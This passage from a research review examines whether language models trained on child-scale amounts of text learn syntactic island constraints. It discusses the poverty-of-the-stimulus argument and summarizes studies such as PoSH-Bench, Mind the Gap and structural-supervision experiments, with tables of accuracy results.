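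Ross's exceptions allow a better test because the relation between the verb phrases can change while most of the words stay the same. He accepted gaps after "went to the store and bought" but not after "went to the store and didn't buy" or "went to the store and have bought". If the link depends mainly on the first verb phrase, it should survive these changes. If it weakens as it does for people, the model is responding to the whole coordination, though it could be responding to its structure or to whether it describes one event. The test also needs ordinary one-clause sentences with the same negation or tense as controls, in case these changes make every gap less likely.

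Even a clear answer for "and" might not apply to other islands. In a relative clause, the noun being described already has a gap, and in an embedded question, another question word is already at the front of the clause. Models may reject gaps in these clauses for reasons unrelated to the meaning of "and". GPT-4o succeeded on coordination but failed on subject clauses, which also suggests that one type of island can't represent the others.

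None of these studies ran the intervention that would test Ross's claim directly. A researcher would learn the direction that separates good from bad coordination in questions, then apply it to relative clauses and topicalisation, such as "the prize that she baked cookies and won __" and "That prize, she baked cookies and won __". If it made gaps more likely there too, the constructions would share at least part of the restriction. Applying it to gaps after "whether" or "the claim that" would test for a wider restriction of the kind Chomsky proposed. Both tests also need sentences without a filler, such as "I know that she baked cookies and won", where the direction should have little effect. If it made gaps more likely there as well, it would only be raising the probability that the sentence ends early.

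## How much and what kind of text a model needs to learn islands

GPT-2 and Pythia learned English from billions of words. By age five, a child has heard fewer than 100 million but already rejects gaps in some islands. Many linguists conclude that children can't learn islands from what they hear alone. Researchers can test part of that argument by training small models on about as much text as a child hears.

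### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The argument goes back to Chomsky, and *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* sets it out in five steps. For islands, they run like this:

1. A child has to find the right rule among many candidates, such as "a gap can occur anywhere" and "a gap can't occur in an adjunct".
2. What the child hears is limited and fits several of these rules.
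3. Children still settle on the right one.
4. It isn't obvious how a learner with only general learning abilities could do this.
5. Children must therefore have built-in biases that are specific to language.

Step 2 depends on what evidence a child gets. Nobody corrects children when they violate islands, and grammatical sentences can't directly show a ban because they only show where gaps are allowed. That leaves indirect evidence, meaning sentences from which a learner might infer the rule.

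Much of the indirect evidence is rare too. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) repeats counts that Colin Phillips discussed in 2013. Among 11,308 utterances addressed to children, 159 had an object gap in a lower clause without "that", as in "What did Ben say Anna bought __?" Only two had a non-subject gap in a clause with "that". A child therefore hears questions like "What did Ben say that Anna bought __?" hardly more often than gaps in islands, yet has to accept the first and reject the second.

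For step 3, *Filling in the Mechanisms* cites experiments in which children represent filler-gap dependencies at 18 months. Sensitivity to islands appears later. In the studies that *A Unified Assessment* collects, three-year-olds scored 67% on adjunct islands and four-year-olds scored 78%. On complex noun phrases, children aged three to four scored 55%, and those aged four to five scored 92.5%. The children acted out sentences or produced their own, so these figures aren't comparable with a model's accuracy on sentence pairs.

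A language model can test step 4 because it starts training without any rules of grammar. If it learns an island from the kind and amount of language a child hears, that language contains enough evidence for at least one learner without such rules. The argument would then fail for that island, even if children learn it some other way.

### Controlling the training text

To find out which text matters, researchers have to train the models themselves. The usual experiment has four steps:

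1. Fix the amount of text.
2. Remove all sentences of a chosen kind. For a control version, remove equally many sentences at random.
3. Train several models on each version, from different random starting values.
4. Give all of them the same test.

If the first version lowers scores more than the control, the missing sentences had helped the models learn.

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, wrote a program that finds questions and relative clauses in transcripts. They ran it on 57 collections of speech by and to children and found that main-clause questions were about ten times as frequent as embedded questions or relative clauses. They then removed each construction separately from about two million words of speech to children and trained 15 models on each reduced version. Removing a construction hurt the models' performance on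 it more than on the other two, which suggests that the models learned the constructions largely separately. Howitt and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by adding sentences rather than removing them.

Models learned more successfully from indirect evidence in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), where removing the direct examples of many BLiMP constructions lowered accuracy only slightly. Zhou and colleagues removed much broader categories from a very small amount of text, which left their models fewer related sentences to learn from and may explain the difference.

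Neither experiment tested islands, and an island has no direct examples to remove. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a method that may suit islands better because it doesn't require guessing which sentences matter. They estimated how much each training sentence contributed to a model's preference for the good sentence in BLiMP pairs. After setting aside direct examples, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model. For all 15 phenomena they studied, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of 12 percentage points. The influential sentences resembled the tested construction more in structure than in vocabulary. For an island, the method could identify the ordinary sentences from which a model learns where gaps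 don't belong.

### PoSH-Bench from 10 to 100 million words

Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 to 60 million. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* therefore trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, and also on 100 million to represent early adolescence. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller sets is transcribed speech, including speech to children, conversation and film subtitles. The rest is mostly simple writing.

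The models were transformers, recurrent networks and a five-word model, which predicts each word from the four before it. PoSH-Bench's pairs come from templates filled with common words, and a model gets a pair right if the good sentence has the lower average surprisal. These are the percentages correct, averaged over three copies of each network:

| Island | Model | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
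|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct | Transformer | 69.8 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 94.3 |
| | Recurrent network | 89.3 | 83.5 | 90.1 | 94.6 |
| | Five-word model | 54.0 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 80.4 |
| Embedded question | Transformer | 90.7 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 |
| | Recurrent network | 89.7 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| | Five-word model | 78.6 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Complex noun phrase | Transformer | 43.3 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 65.4 |
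| | Recurrent network | 53.7 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 62.1 |
| | Five-word model | 34.8 | 35.8 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
| Average | Transformer | 67.9 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| | Recurrent network | 77.6 | 75.4 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| | Five-word model | 55.8 | 62.7 | 72.0 | 63.9 |

The transformers' average score rose by nearly 14 points, but only their scores on adjuncts improved steadily. Their scores on embedded questions fell, and those on complex noun phrases went up and down. The recurrent networks scored ten points higher than the transformers when trained on 10 million words and about the same when trained on more, so the transformers had no clear advantage with this little text.

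Adjuncts give better evidence of learning than embedded questions, which the five-word model could solve without connecting a distant filler to its gap. On adjuncts, the transformer scored 31 points higher than the five-word model when both were trained on 50 million words, and 14 points higher at 100 million.

On complex noun phrases, the five-word model usually scored well below 50%, so short word sequences must favour the bad sentence. For example, "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" ends in the ordinary phrase "like the girl", while the good sentence ends in the odd-looking "the girl like". A network has to overcome this misleading cue, so its low score may understate what it has learned about the island.

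The kind of text made little difference to the transformers. Those trained on Wikipedia averaged between 68% and 78% on islands, close to those trained on other text at every size. Recurrent networks did 2 to 11 points worse when trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's sentences are three times as long on average as those in the other text, so more complicated sentences didn't make islands easier to learn.

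The work also includes a filtered version of each of the three smaller sets. The filter removed questions with a relative clause attached to the subject, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", because they help a learner form yes-no questions correctly. It wasn't meant to affect islands, but the good sentences in the complex noun phrase pairs, such as "What did Ruth who helped the girl like __?", also have a relative clause attached to the subject. Transformers trained on the filtered sets scored 6, 17 and 9 points lower on these pairs at the three sizes.

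The filter removed only about 0.2% of the sentences, so this would be a large effect if it is real. It would mean the score depends partly on whether a model was trained on grammatical questions of this kind, not only on whether it has learned where gaps are forbidden. But the evidence is shaky, because scores varied by about ten points between copies of some of these transformers, and the recurrent networks did better when trained without the questions at two of the three sizes.

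### Stricter scoring at the same scale

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Mind the Gap*. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on 10 and 100 million words, mostly language produced by or for children. They measured licensing interactions on 20 items per construction, and also checked the two halves separately.

The model trained on 10 million words showed no significant licensing interaction in any construction, even without an island. The model trained on 100 million words linked fillers to object gaps in ordinary sentences. It also showed an island effect for embedded questions when the researchers measured the whole clause, but not when they measured only the words just after the gap. It linked fillers to gaps inside adjuncts too, with no island effect. *A Unified Assessment* describes these results as a failure on both islands, which is too harsh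 for embedded questions.

Much of the conflict with PoSH-Bench comes from the scoring. Chang and colleagues also ran an easier test that compared the average surprisal of all the good sentences with that of all the bad ones. The 100-million-word model passed it for both islands, including adjuncts, where it had failed the stricter test. Most of the bad sentences in that comparison have a filler without a gap or a gap without a filler, so a model can pass without knowing anything about islands. PoSH-Bench's pairs do contrast island violations with good sentences, but they also let a model use local cues.

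The problem is clearest in models trained on 10 million words. Chang and colleagues' model didn't reliably link fillers to gaps even in ordinary sentences, yet the transformers in *A Unified Assessment* chose the good sentence in 91% of the embedded-question pairs, probably by relying on words like "whether".

The failures are uncertain too, because a test with 20 items can miss a small effect. The result also depends on when training stops. After 15 passes through the text, the model trained on 100 million words had lost its island effect for embedded questions, but after 20 the effect had returned.

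Chang and colleagues then added 100 sentences with adjunct clauses but no fillers or gaps to the training text. The retrained 100-million-word model improved on one test but still had no adjunct island by the main measure. They took this as evidence that children need innate biases. But the original text already had more than 20,000 adjunct clauses, and 100 more without gaps add almost no information about where gaps can occur. A better experiment would add grammatical questions with a gap outside the adjunct clause, such as "What did you buy __ before Anna called?"

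### Supplying sentence structure

If small models fail because they can't work out how words group into phrases, giving them the phrases should help. Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* by training three recurrent networks on the same 950,000 words of news text. The first received only the words. The second also learned to predict where each phrase begins and ends, and its type, such as noun phrase or verb phrase. The third did the same and combined each finished phrase into a single unit, which shortens the distance across a long subject. The researchers removed the annotations that connect fillers to gaps, so all three networks had to learn that relation themselves.

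The third network linked filler and gap more strongly than the words-only network in 8 of the 13 conditions where a link is correct. The results for islands were mixed:

| Gap inside | Words only | Phrases predicted | Phrases predicted and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjunct | Link not weaker | Link not weaker | No link |
| Embedded question | Link not clearly weaker | Link not clearly weaker | Link not clearly weaker |
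| Complex noun phrase | Weaker link | Weaker link | Weaker link |
| Phrase as subject | Link remains | Weaker link | Weaker link |

Wilcox and colleagues called the island results inconclusive. In a separate test with grammatical sentences, both networks with phrase structure lost the link after a single extra clause. Adjunct and relative clause islands also contain an extra clause, so the networks may have lost the link there for that reason and not because of the islands.

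The results for subject phrases are more convincing because "I know what a painting of __ sold for a high price" adds no clause. Neither of the networks tested in 2018 had learned this restriction from 90 million or a billion words, but the two with phrase structure showed it after less than one million. Their link between "what" and the gap didn't weaken significantly in the matching object phrase ("bought a painting of __"), but it was already fairly weak for objects, so it had less room to drop.

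### Building in a bias

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* tried three milder kinds of help on a small transformer trained on the filtered 10-million-word text:

- Brackets. Before it saw any English, the model practised on artificial strings of matching brackets, which contain nested dependencies.
- Trees. Training pushed the model's attention, which controls how much each earlier word affects a prediction, to follow the grammatical relations in the sentence.
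- Short memory. The model at first concentrated on recent words, then gradually took in more. This follows Elissa Newport's proposal that children's limited memory helps them learn by keeping the pieces small.

The short-memory version subtracts a penalty from the attention score of a word *d* places back, where *t* counts the passes through the text:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.6^{\,t} \times d$$

On the first pass, a filler ten words back has a penalty of 6, which multiplies its weight relative to the current word by e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.002. The penalty falls to 0.78 by the fifth pass, which raises the factor to 0.46, and by the tenth pass the factor is 0.94. The model therefore learns local patterns first and can connect distant fillers to their gaps only later.

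Trees gave the best scores on general grammar benchmarks, but that advantage didn't extend to islands. Training on brackets combined with a short memory did help with islands, though neither contains any information about English phrases. This seems to conflict with the 2019 study, but the networks in that study learned phrase boundaries, while the trees in the later work recorded relations between individual words. The later work also scored sentence pairs, so it's unclear whether the models got better at the islands themselves or at using local cues.

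### What success and failure would show

None of these models has passed a strict test when trained on only about as many words as a child hears. Even if one did, children could still have innate biases. Ziv and colleagues point out that a theory with strong built-in biases might still better explain why the same patterns recur across languages. Ross thought that two of his constraints held in every language, and a model trained only on English can't explain that.

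A model can fail, as in Lan and colleagues' tests, because the text lacks the evidence it needs or because the model can't use that evidence. Training the same design on more text helps to separate the two. On PoSH-Bench's complex noun phrases, the transformer scored 65% after 100 million words, while GPT-2, which has the same design, scored 95% after about eight billion. The text evidently contains evidence that helps with these pairs, but this design needs far more text than a child hears to use it. Children may be better learners, and that advantage need not be specific to language. They also hear intonation and usually know what the speaker is talking about, though blind children learn language without seeing what is being discussed.

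A person hearing 30,000 words a day would need about 820,000 years to hear as much as Meta's LLaMA 3.2 trained on. The success of a model trained on so much text can't show what a child could learn, as Lan and colleagues argued for GPT-3. Its failures are more informative. For instance, GPT-4o's trouble with subject clauses is more likely to come from the model or the test than from a shortage of text.
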